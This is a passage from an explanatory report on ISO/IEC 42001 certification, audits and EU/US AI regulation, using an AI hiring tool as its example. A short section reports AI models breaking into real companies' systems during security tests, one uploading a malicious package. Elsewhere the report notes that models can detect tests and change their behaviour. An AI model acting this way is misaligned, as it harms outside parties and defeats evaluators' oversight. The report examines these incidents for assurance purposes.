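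ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to determine whether the management system can ensure that the firm meets its legal obligations, but a note adds that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The audit team needs to know the legal obligations that apply to AI, and it can ask how the firm keeps track of discrimination law and who acts when the law changes. It does not decide whether a particular gap in outcomes between men and women is unlawful, and a court could still find against a firm that had passed.

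### One missing bias test

Suppose the firm's release procedure requires a bias test before every release, and one of the four releases in the sample has no report. The auditor can't just note that "bias testing needs improvement". A nonconformity has to refer to a specific requirement and describe the evidence in detail:

> Requirement: ISO/IEC 42001, clause 8.1; release procedure, step 6 (attach the bias test report before release).
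>
> Finding: The firm released version 4.2 on 11 June without a bias test.
>
> Evidence: The release log shows the date. The test folder contains no report for this version. The head of data science confirmed in an interview that nobody ran the test.

The auditor discusses the finding with the firm, which may resolve it by producing a report the auditor had not seen. If they still disagree, the auditor records the disagreement and refers it to the certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids auditors from recording a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement".

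The auditor then grades the nonconformity. LRQA classes it as major if an element of the management system is missing or the client has not implemented it, or if the evidence raises significant doubt that the system can achieve the organisation's objectives or meet legal and customer requirements. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that has not yet significantly affected what the system can do.

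A sensible auditor who found one report out of four missing would ask for the other eight. One missing report looks like a minor finding, but if four of the other eight were missing too, the test would be optional in practice and the finding should be major.

The grade could also depend on what the test would have shown. Suppose the firm runs it during the audit and finds a 14-point gap in a version that employers have used for five months. According to LRQA, a major nonconformity is generally one that is "already affecting system effectiveness or deliverables". This finding would fit that description, but another auditor might grade it only on how often the firm skipped the test. Two auditors could therefore grade the same facts differently without either misreading the rules.

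The firm now has to run the missing test on version 4.2 and find out why nobody ran it in June. It might give the cause as "human error; we have reminded staff", which explains very little. A better analysis would show that only the head of data science could run the test, that she was on leave in June, and that the sales team had promised a customer the new version that week. The firm could then train a deputy and give that person the power to delay a release. The auditor may have guessed all this on the first day but must not suggest the cause or the solution. However, the certification body has to decide whether the causes and corrective actions are acceptable, so it can reject a poor analysis.

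Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the firm to deal with the consequences of a nonconformity, as applicable. If the late test shows a 14-point gap, that should include telling the employers who used version 4.2. Some of them may still have time to reconsider the women it ranked too low.

### When no procedure requires the test

A second supplier sells a similar tool. It tests the tool's accuracy before each release but has never tested for bias, and its procedures don't mention bias testing. The auditor can't use the finding above, because this supplier has followed its own documents.

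The auditor can also rely on ISO/IEC 42006, which makes it an objective of every audit to ensure that the client "based on the risk assessment, has identified the necessary controls". If the supplier's risk register lists unfair ranking but no control addresses it, the auditor can record a nonconformity against clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires the organisation to determine the controls it needs.

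If the register doesn't include unfair ranking, the auditor has to go back to the requirements on assessing consequences for people (clause 6.1.2) and the system's impact (clause 6.1.4). An impact assessment of a hiring tool that omits discrimination is hard to defend. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body also has to ensure that the risk assessment adequately reflects the client's activities. Control A.6.2.5, if the supplier has included it, requires the system to meet "appropriate requirements" before deployment, so the supplier would also have to explain why fairness isn't one of them.

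The hardest case is a supplier that considered bias and dismissed it. The supplier might rate the risk as low in its register "because we remove names from CVs". The auditor needs to know that a model can infer sex from other details, such as membership of a women's football club. The standard requires risk assessments to produce valid results, so the auditor can ask for the evidence behind the rating. But the rating is a matter of judgement, and a supplier's confident data scientist may out-argue an auditor with one year of AI experience.

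Even if the auditor's finding stands, the supplier chooses the remedy. It could introduce a bias test on 40 CVs with a lenient limit, and the auditor would have to argue that such a small test can't treat the risk. The auditor needed only minutes to establish the finding against the first firm, which had set itself a demanding rule and broken it once. A finding against the second supplier depends on several steps of reasoning, and the supplier can contest any of them.

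### The certification decision

The audit team recommends whether to certify, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to leave the decision to people who did not take part in the audit. At LRQA, the office carries out an independent technical review of the auditor's recommendation. Under ISO/IEC 42006, reviewers must meet the same education, experience and training requirements as auditors. The person who makes the decision can be a generalist if someone else has reviewed the report.

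This separation helps when an auditor has become too friendly with a client or graded a serious failure as minor, but it is less useful for problems the audit team never noticed, because the reviewers work mainly from what the team wrote.

The grade of a finding determines what has to happen before the firm gets its certificate. For a major nonconformity, the certification body has to verify that the firm has corrected it and dealt with the cause. If the body can't verify this within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification. For a minor nonconformity, the body only has to accept the firm's plan to address it. The firm could therefore receive its certificate before anyone has run the missing test on version 4.2.

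A firm that disagrees with a certification decision can appeal, and the certification body must assign the appeal to people who neither audited the firm nor made the decision.

### Surveillance and renewal

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body audits the firm again in the first and second years, with the first visit no more than 12 months after the certification decision. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires only one surveillance audit per calendar year, but LRQA normally visits every six months. With about 4.3 auditor days a year, the auditors can't repeat the whole audit, so they always review internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities, and sample the rest. At the firm, they would check whether every release since the audit has a bias report, and whether the deputy has ever used the power to delay a release.

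Yearly visits suit an AI tool less well than a factory because the tool's language model may change overnight. ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses this by requiring the certification body to agree on additional surveillance with the client for high-risk or sensitive systems. According to JSA, the agreement can include parameters that trigger a closer look. The firm and its certification body could choose a new model version, a measured gap above ten points, or a sudden rise in complaints. If one of these occurred, the certification body would have to evaluate whether further action was needed. The standard sets no parameters itself, so a timid certification body could agree to ones that will never be reached.

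The firm must also report major changes to its management system without delay. The certification body can visit at short notice, or unannounced, to investigate a complaint or follow up on a change.

Applicants have a small part in this process. A rejected applicant can complain to the certification body, but first needs to know that the employer used the tool, which firm supplied it and who certified that firm. The certification body must consider how effective the firm's management system is and, if the complaint is valid, pass it on to the firm. It has no duty to correct the ranking, but it decides with the firm and the applicant whether to make the outcome public. At the next surveillance audit, the auditors must review the record of complaints.

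If the firm seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses its surveillance audits, the certification body must suspend the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid. Most suspensions should last no longer than six months. If the firm hasn't resolved the problem by the deadline, the certification body withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from the certificate's scope.

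In the third year the certification body audits the whole system again and reviews how it performed over the full period. This takes at least 8.7 auditor days for the firm. The auditors should treat three minor findings about missing bias tests in three years as more serious than any one of them alone. The firm has to correct any major nonconformity, and the certification body has to verify the correction, before the old certificate expires. If they miss that date, they have six months to finish the outstanding work and restore the certificate. After that, the firm has to go through at least stage 2 again.

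## Reading a certificate and comparing other kinds of assurance

An employer that is thinking of buying the ranking tool asks the firm for proof of its certification and receives a PDF. Apart from names, addresses and a certificate number, it contains five lines:

> Standard: ISO/IEC 42001:2023
>
> Scope: Development, testing, supply and support of the applicant-ranking tool at head office, as AI producer, provider and customer
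>
> Statement of applicability: version 3
>
> Granted: 1 December 2026
>
> Expires: 30 November 2029
>
> This certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

### What to check

The employer should read the scope first, because the auditors had no reason to examine anything outside it. The scope should name the product and the activities that affect applicants. A scope of "supply and support" would leave out the bias tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* says organisations can scope their certification "as they see fit". This slightly overstates their freedom, since the scope must include all significant processes relevant to the AI system, but organisations do choose which systems to submit for certification.

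NABCB's checklist does not require an entry for the firm's roles, but one is useful. If the firm described itself only as a provider, the employer should ask whether the auditors looked at how it manages the language model it buys.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the statement of applicability defines the scope of certification, and the certificate must give its version. The version number does not describe the controls, so the employer should ask for the document itself. The request is not unusual, since OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists an "ISO SoA" among its documents. If the firm sends version 4, the employer should ask what has changed since version 3, because the firm may have added a control or dropped the form that applicants use to report errors.

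An accreditation symbol is optional, so a certificate without one may still come from an accredited body. Even when a certificate has a symbol, the body that issued it may be accredited to audit quality management but not AI. The employer can check on the accreditation body's website whether the certification body's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

EY CertifyPoint (2026) reissued Google Cloud's quality management certificate (ISO 9001) on 29 July 2026, but it expires on 10 June 2027. A reader who noticed only the first date might assume the certificate was valid for another three years. Its most important part, the scope, is on the second page, so a supplier that sent only the first page would leave it out.

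A PDF of a certificate doesn't change when the certification body suspends the certificate, so the employer should ask the body for its current status. The body must disclose a certificate's status and scope on request, except in rare cases where the client has a reason, such as security, to restrict disclosure. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search for the firm's certified clients by company name, certificate number or standard.

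The employer would learn more from the audit report than from the certificate because the report contains the findings. The certification body must keep the report confidential unless the client consents or the law requires disclosure. A regulator with the right legal powers may therefore be able to demand it, but a buyer has to ask the supplier for it.

### Why the certificate can't go on the product

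ISO/IEC 42006 requires the sentence about labelling. The certificate covers the management system, so the firm may not label the tool as certified.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 has a similar rule for certification marks. Clients can't put them on a product, on its packaging or anywhere else that would suggest the product conforms. They also can't put them on laboratory test reports, which arguably includes the firm's bias reports. The rule was evidently written with boxed goods in mind, since it defines packaging as whatever can be removed "without the product disintegrating". The ranking tool has no packaging, but a badge on its login screen would look very much like a product label.

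The firm could write on its website that a named certification body has certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001. It couldn't advertise "our ISO-certified ranking tool" or imply that the certificate covers a second product outside the scope. If it did, the certification body would have to act, and could ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publish the violation or go to court.

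The certificate also does not insure anyone against a bad ranking. Certification bodies need insurance or equivalent cover, but according to a note in ISO/IEC 42006, this "is not product liability". It concerns breaches of organisational obligations that result from non-compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification.

### What AI companies have certified

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024 and named four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Bedrock gives customers access to language models, so the firm might buy its model there. The certificate would then cover AWS's management of Bedrock but not the firm's own work. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* tell customers that they are "not automatically certified by association", and refer them to the certificate for the services in scope. AWS also reports that its first surveillance audit, in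 November 2025, produced no findings, though surveillance auditors check only a sample.

Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists two services, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A firm that bought a model through Microsoft's cloud would need separate evidence for that service. Microsoft offers customers the certificate and the audit report, and tells those seeking certification to have an assessor examine their own controls. According to Microsoft (2025), the certification body was Mastermind, which is accredited by the International Accreditation Service.

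Google's scope sounds wider. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced the certification, and Google's ISO/IEC 42001 page lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. The page describes these products as "certified", which is best read as shorthand for certification of the management system behind them. It doesn't specify which activities the certificate covers, including whether training and testing the underlying models are in scope. It refers customers to IAF CertSearch, an international database, for the certificate.

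The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to establish. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that January that Schellman had certified its AI management system under accreditation from ANAB, the US accreditation body. The announcement doesn't name the products or activities in scope and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry dated 21 October 2025, also without a scope. An Anthropic support article about commercial products such as Claude for Work lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the company's credentials and directs users of consumer products to another page. The certificate may still cover consumer products, and a buyer would need to read it to find out.

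OpenAI's public pages are inconsistent about whether it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Its *Security & privacy* page describes an ISO/IEC 42001 management system that covers its consumer and business products and its models, "in its role as an AI producer and AI provider". This is the clearest public statement of roles among the five companies. But the sentence refers to maintaining a system, while the equivalent sentence about information security refers to certifications. A badge further down the page reads "ISO 42001 Certified", but the page names no certification body. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which shows what auditors have covered for each product, has columns for information security and privacy standards but none for ISO/IEC 42001. The Trust Portal lists four other ISO standards but not this one. OpenAI may have updated one page before the others, and a buyer could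 settle the matter by asking for the certificate.

### Break-ins during security tests

Three AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026 that help show how much a certificate covers. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

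Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

Anthropic probably held a valid certificate at the time, since it announced its certificate in January 2025 and certificates normally last three years. Its announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" as part of its management system, but that doesn't establish that the certificate covered these security tests. Google also advertises a certificate, but its page names the Gemini app, and an audit of how Google runs an app doesn't necessarily cover the people who test whether a Gemini model can hack. It is unclear whether Meta holds a certificate. These facts don't establish whether certification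 worked.

Even if a developer's certificate covered the tests, a break-in would not by itself be a nonconformity. As with the missing bias test, an auditor could easily write the finding if the developer's own procedure required staff to confirm before each test that the model had no internet access, and nobody did. Without such a procedure, the auditor would have to use the risk assessment to argue for a nonconformity.

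The developer would also have to consider whether to notify its certification body, to which it must report, without delay, anything that may affect the management system's ability to keep meeting the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, changes in key staff and major changes to processes, but not incidents. A faulty test set-up that let a model attack strangers seems to fit the general wording, but a developer could argue that it had corrected one setting and that the rest of its management system was sound.

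A company whose systems the model entered could complain to the certification body, as a rejected applicant can. The body could then send auditors at short notice, but the rules say only that such audits "may be necessary", so a complaint doesn't guarantee one.

Suspension requires a serious or persistent failure to meet the certification requirements. Four break-ins might amount to a persistent failure if the developer had known about the first and had not fixed its cause. If it discovered all four in a single review, they might count as one failure with four consequences. The certification body would have to judge. Outsiders could find out whether the certificate was still valid, but they might never learn the body's reasons or how a complaint had ended. A certificate that remains valid after an incident could therefore mean either that auditors investigated and were satisfied or that nobody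 investigated.

### Assurance that examines the system

An employer that wants to know how well the tool works needs evidence about the tool. The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue offers one way to collect it. Its six dimensions are fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

Before using the catalogue to improve a facial-expression system, Autischer and colleagues tried it on the original software. Nobody was developing that software any more, so they could record its faults but not fix them, and the exercise became a pass-or-fail test. An employer assessing a finished tool would be in much the same position, although a list of faults may be all it needs to decide whether to buy.

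Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 would be closest to what many people think an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is. The certification body evaluates a product, process or service against requirements in a standard or certification scheme. Someone has to write those requirements first. For a ranking tool, that means agreeing on the fairness measures and limits that the AI standards leave open.

AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, combines questions about a company's processes with software that tests its AI system for properties such as fairness and robustness. A company can run the tests itself and show the report to customers. The framework gives companies a common way to support their claims but sets no ethical standard for them to pass.

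Independent evaluators also test AI models, often before release and often for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that capable models can increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour. It cites the evaluation organisation METR for the view that testing capabilities before release is no longer enough to hold developers accountable. A simpler problem for the employer is that an evaluator may establish that the language model can't help a criminal without learning anything about how the firm's tool treats a career break.

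| Assurance | Object | Criteria | Who sets the pass mark | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management system | The standard and the operator's own procedures | The operator, for its AI | The operator tests the AI; a certification body audits the management system |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | One AI application | Criteria on six dimensions | The assessor judges whether the evidence meets each criterion | The developer or an outside assessor |
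| Certification under ISO/IEC 17065 | Product, process or service | A standard or scheme with requirements for it | Whoever writes the standard or scheme | The certification body or a laboratory it uses |
| AI Verify | AI system and the processes around it | Governance principles, process checks and technical tests | The company | The company, or a tester it hires |
| Independent model evaluation | Usually a model | The evaluator's tasks | Often nobody; the developer decides which results would delay release | The evaluator |

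Of these, only product certification would have someone other than the developer or the assessor set the pass mark, and it requires a suitable scheme. Until one exists, the employer can ask to run the tool on its own past vacancies and set its own limit.

### A proposal for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a new kind of certificate for AI systems in a paper that the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns outcomes that outsiders can verify. They argue that companies do plenty of work on responsible AI, but buyers can't see it. The result resembles the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims. Publishing more information doesn't solve this,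 because a company that documents its system's weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids both problems.

In a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The sample is small and includes no employers buying recruitment software, though such employers may well have the same difficulty.

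The paper scores ten instruments as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance, life-cycle coverage and credibility; partial on measurement and legitimacy with stakeholders; and none on impact and market signalling. The AI RMF scores higher on measurement and impact but lower on assurance. No instrument is strong on impact, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme aimed at consumers, is strong on market signalling.

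These scores come from desk research, and the paper refers to eight dimensions although its table shows seven. The lowest possible score for market signalling is also hard to reconcile with the way AWS, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic advertise their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The certificates do send buyers a signal, but the paper's stronger criticism is that they don't help buyers compare two products.

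The proposed scheme would assess deployed systems over their whole life and produce results that buyers can compare. Its certifiers would be independent of the AI industry and subject to outside oversight, including regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. The scheme would also require evidence of benefit, at least for the higher tiers. The firm might earn the lowest tier with its existing test reports, but to move up it would have to show a benefit such as better hiring decisions or fairer access to interviews.

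The proposal models its tiers on LEED, a rating system for green buildings that awards four levels and doesn't require perfection on any one criterion. This approach suits energy and water better than discrimination, because excellent security and documentation shouldn't offset a ranking tool's bad treatment of women. Much would therefore depend on the minimum level of risk control that the proposal also calls for. The paper gives no figure for that minimum, so a scheme would still have to choose one, but it could then apply the same figure to every supplier.

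Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that companies lack the means to measure all this. They reply that leading AI developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. Thresholds could then rise as methods improve. This reply is more convincing for those developers than for a firm with 60 people working on AI. It is also more convincing for risk than for benefit, since the paper finds no mature and widely adopted set of measures for whether AI helps the people it affects.

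They answer the objection that this is a job for the law by saying that certification would complement regulation and could start sooner. They cite a Connecticut law of June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent verification organisations.

The last objection, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider perhaps the most practical, is that buyers may not care about the certificate. Many choose on price, speed or brand. The researchers accept this and want the certificate to count in purchasing rules and in the decisions of insurers and investors. They cite SOC 2 as a precedent. This auditing standard for how securely companies handle customer data became almost compulsory in practice once large customers started asking suppliers for it. But those customers had their own data to protect. An employer that buys a ranking tool has less at stake when the tool rejects a good applicant,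 because the employer may never find out whom it missed.

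## Using the standards to meet legal duties

A company that faces a regulator or a court has to know what counts as legal proof. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary and create no legal duty by themselves, but documents like them gain legal force in four main ways.

The strongest legal effect a standard can have is a presumption of compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that follows a standard with this effect is treated as meeting the matching legal requirement until somebody shows otherwise. A defence, which some US states offer, is weaker because a company needs it only after being accused of breaking the law. The company must then prove that it followed a recognised framework, usually along with other facts.

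Contracts can also make a standard binding. An employer that requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification can reserve the right to end the contract if the firm that supplies its ranking tool loses its certificate. Public buyers can do the same, and Dhiman notes that the NIST framework is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement. Rejected applicants are not parties to these contracts, so they usually cannot enforce them.

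Fourth, a firm accused of negligence can show that it followed a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care. This helps but doesn't decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for sending them out without working radios, although tug owners had no general custom of supplying them. A firm that held a certificate but never tested for bias could also lose. The evidence may not help at all in discrimination cases, because in both the US and the EU a claim can succeed without proof of intent or carelessness if a practice disadvantages one group and the employer can't justify it.

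### What the AI Act asks of a hiring tool

The AI Act lists employment among its high-risk uses. Under the Act, the firm is the provider of the tool and each employer is a deployer. The main requirements for the tool are these:

| Article | Subject | What it could mean for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Find and reduce risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights; test the tool before sale |
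| 10 | Data | Use data that represent the people who will apply, and look for bias in them |
| 11 and 12 | Documentation and logs | Keep a technical file; record automatically what the tool did |
| 13 | Transparency | Tell employers what the tool can and can't do |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the tool so that recruiters can understand and overrule it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep it |
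| 17 | Quality management | Run a documented system that keeps the product compliant |

For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the provider assesses conformity itself, and no outside body has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. The provider prepares the documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and answers to the authorities afterwards, so it needs to know in advance what evidence they will accept.

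The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply to hiring tools on 2 August 2026, partly because standards were missing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into the regulated products listed in the Act's Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

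If a system is already on the market when the rules take effect, most of them don't apply until its design changes significantly. The firm shouldn't rely on this exemption for long. A new language model changes how the tool reads every CV, so the firm would have trouble arguing that the change is insignificant.

### How Article 40 works

Article 40 creates the presumption of compliance only for harmonised standards. The Commission first requests these from the European standards bodies, which for AI are CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. Experts in their joint committee, JTC 21, write the text. Commission officials attend the meetings but, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, do not take part in the drafting.

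Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has no special legal effect until it is cited. After that, a provider that follows all or part of it can claim the presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers.

Suppose the Commission had cited a risk-management standard, the firm had followed it, and a national authority suspected that the tool ranked women too low. The authority would have to presume that the firm's process satisfies Article 9 unless it had evidence that the firm had departed from the standard or that the standard left something out. Without the standard, the firm would have to explain why its process complies. The presumption wouldn't protect an employer against a discrimination claim from one of the women, because that claim rests on a different law.

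Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can show compliance by other means, but it must then make the whole case itself, which is expensive for a firm of this size. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation, which limits or removes the presumption of conformity.

The firm can't get this protection from its model supplier. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models and had instead pointed their developers to a code of practice. The European Parliament explains that only harmonised standards carry the presumption. Even if the model's developer follows the code, the firm still has to demonstrate that its finished tool complies.

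### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", according to the endorsement notice in the ISO/IEC text. National bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. A European standard becomes a harmonised one only if it is adopted at the Commission's request, and it brings a presumption of conformity only after it is cited in the Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 has not been cited for the AI Act, so it does not bring that presumption, although firms can now call it "EN ISO/IEC 42001", which can sound like EU approval of its content.

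The European Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover the quality management system required by Article 17 of the EU AI Act, and ruled the standard unsuitable. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had found "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and in the purposes of the two systems.

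*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, observes that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The brief also calls for standards that cover each product from the first idea to monitoring after sale, and not just the organisation that makes it. Documents that contain only guidance, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk, can't support the presumption of conformity.

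ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act define risk differently, but a firm can narrow the gap by adopting the Guide 51 definition, which the standard allows. That definition is close to the Act's, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The JRC accepts that some of the standard's clauses are relevant and could be reused in a European standard.

The standard and the Act also differ in who makes the final decision, and this difference is harder to remove. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the firm's managers can accept a 12-point gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, and an auditor checks whether they did so properly. Under the Act, the firm also judges first whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but a public authority can disagree, order a correction and have the tool taken off the market. The firm also can't exclude its main product from the Act's scope, because the duties apply to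 the product itself.

Dhiman makes a related criticism of crosswalks, the tables that match clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 to NIST subcategories and articles of the Act. Crosswalks imply that following one document largely satisfies the others, when the three differ in legal status, in what they govern and in their concept of risk. A row that pairs the standard's risk assessment with Article 9 can help the firm find a useful file, but it doesn't establish that the file meets the article's requirements. Autischer and colleagues also warn that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically mean compliance with the Act.

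### One standard cited, the rest in draft

CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, for the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. As of the European Parliament's update a week later, no other standard for the Act had been cited there.

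| Subject | Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted in July, cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Trustworthiness | prEN 18229, in several parts | In development; part 1 covers logging |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Datasets, and bias | Separate drafts | In development |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft standard. Slovenia's standards body issued versions of two such drafts in July 2026, according to the catalogue entries for iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). Both entries describe what happens when the Official Journal cites a standard, which a reader could mistake for a description of the draft itself. A firm can use the drafts to prepare but can't claim a presumption of conformity from them.

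The whole programme is late. CEN and CENELEC accepted the first request in 2023, then missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. According to the JRC, experts often struggled to agree even on which new documents to write and what each should cover. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the standards' structure and scope, how detailed their technical requirements were, and how they fitted together.

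The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might publish guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate.

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17. The standard doesn't establish that the firm's tool uses representative data or that its rankings are accurate, because other standards, still in draft, cover those questions.

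Even for quality management, the firm should read the decision that cites the standard. A recital in the European Commission's standardisation request ties the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and quality management is in Article 17. The Commission evidently thinks a standard can cover Article 17, since it tested ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose. But a lawyer for someone harmed by the tool might still dispute whether the presumption extends to that article.

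### Whether Europe will set the pass marks

Neither the ISO documents nor the Act specifies how good a result has to be, though European standards could have done so. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

The JRC's brief also says that it "may not be possible" for the standards to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It asks instead for general requirements which ensure that the provider's choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". Similarly, for robustness, data quality and human oversight, it says the standard should define how a provider chooses and tests its measures and what evidence the provider keeps. Separate standards for some types of system, such as those that process language,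 may be more specific. The language standards would be the closest match for a tool that reads CVs, but such a tool could read CVs accurately and still rank applicants unfairly.

So the provider will probably still set the figure, but under closer supervision than ISO/IEC 42001 offers. The JRC wants standards to specify the criteria and priorities that providers must follow when choosing between metrics, thresholds and benchmarks. If the final texts do this well, the firm would have to show why its ten-point limit protects applicants, and its managers' approval would no longer be enough. A weak text might require only a documented rationale, which the firm could write with little effort. The drafts can still change before their final votes.

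The Commission's review checklist should make the drafts more precise. Among other criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The last criterion is hard to reconcile with a quality management standard, which inevitably covers much about the company. But Article 17 requires a quality management system, so the Commission could hardly have rejected EN 18286 for that reason.

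### Colorado and Texas

In the United States, following a standard can give a firm a legal defence, but not a presumption of compliance. One of the best-known defences, in Colorado's original 2024 AI Act, no longer exists. It named both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. To use it, a company accused of a violation had to prove that it had found and corrected the problem itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise complied with one of the two documents or an equivalent.

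A certificate would have supported only the second part. If the firm had found a 12-point gap in its own test and corrected the tool, the dated test report and the new release would have proved the first part. If a journalist had found the gap, the certificate alone would not have protected the firm.

Colorado postponed the act until June 2026. Dhiman reports that the state repealed and replaced it that year, so the old defence no longer protects anyone. Many compliance guides and suppliers' web pages date from before the repeal, so the firm should check any promise they make about Colorado against the text of the replacement act.

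Texas's 2025 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, provided that the defendant substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify, but the act doesn't name it.

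Proving "substantial" compliance with the NIST profile would be odd, since the profile is only guidance. According to Dhiman, the profile proposes more than two hundred actions. A court would have to decide how many are enough and whether the firm could omit some, such as those on information about weapons. The firm's best evidence would be a list of the actions it considered, with records of those it took and reasons for omitting the others. The words "latest version" add a further problem, because NIST can revise the profile after the firm has compiled this evidence.

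The Texas defence may matter less to the firm than it first appears. The act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. A tool that shortlists women less often because of an unnoticed flaw would therefore probably not violate this rule, even without the defence. Texas employers are also subject to federal discrimination law, which can cover unintended effects and to which the state defence does not apply. None of these documents would provide the independent bias audit that New York City requires for some hiring tools.

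### Private committees and fundamental rights

The European system gives a lot of influence to unelected experts who work in private organisations. A committee that writes a bias standard may have to decide which differences between groups a provider must measure. That choice affects who gets an interview, because it could determine whether the provider's hiring tool passes.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, took this complaint to the Ombudsman. It cited two rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law (*James Elliott Construction*, 2016) and found an overriding public interest in access to them (*Public.Resource.Org*, 2024). The group argued that standard-writing should therefore meet the rule-of-law principles of openness and accountability. It described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated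 by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

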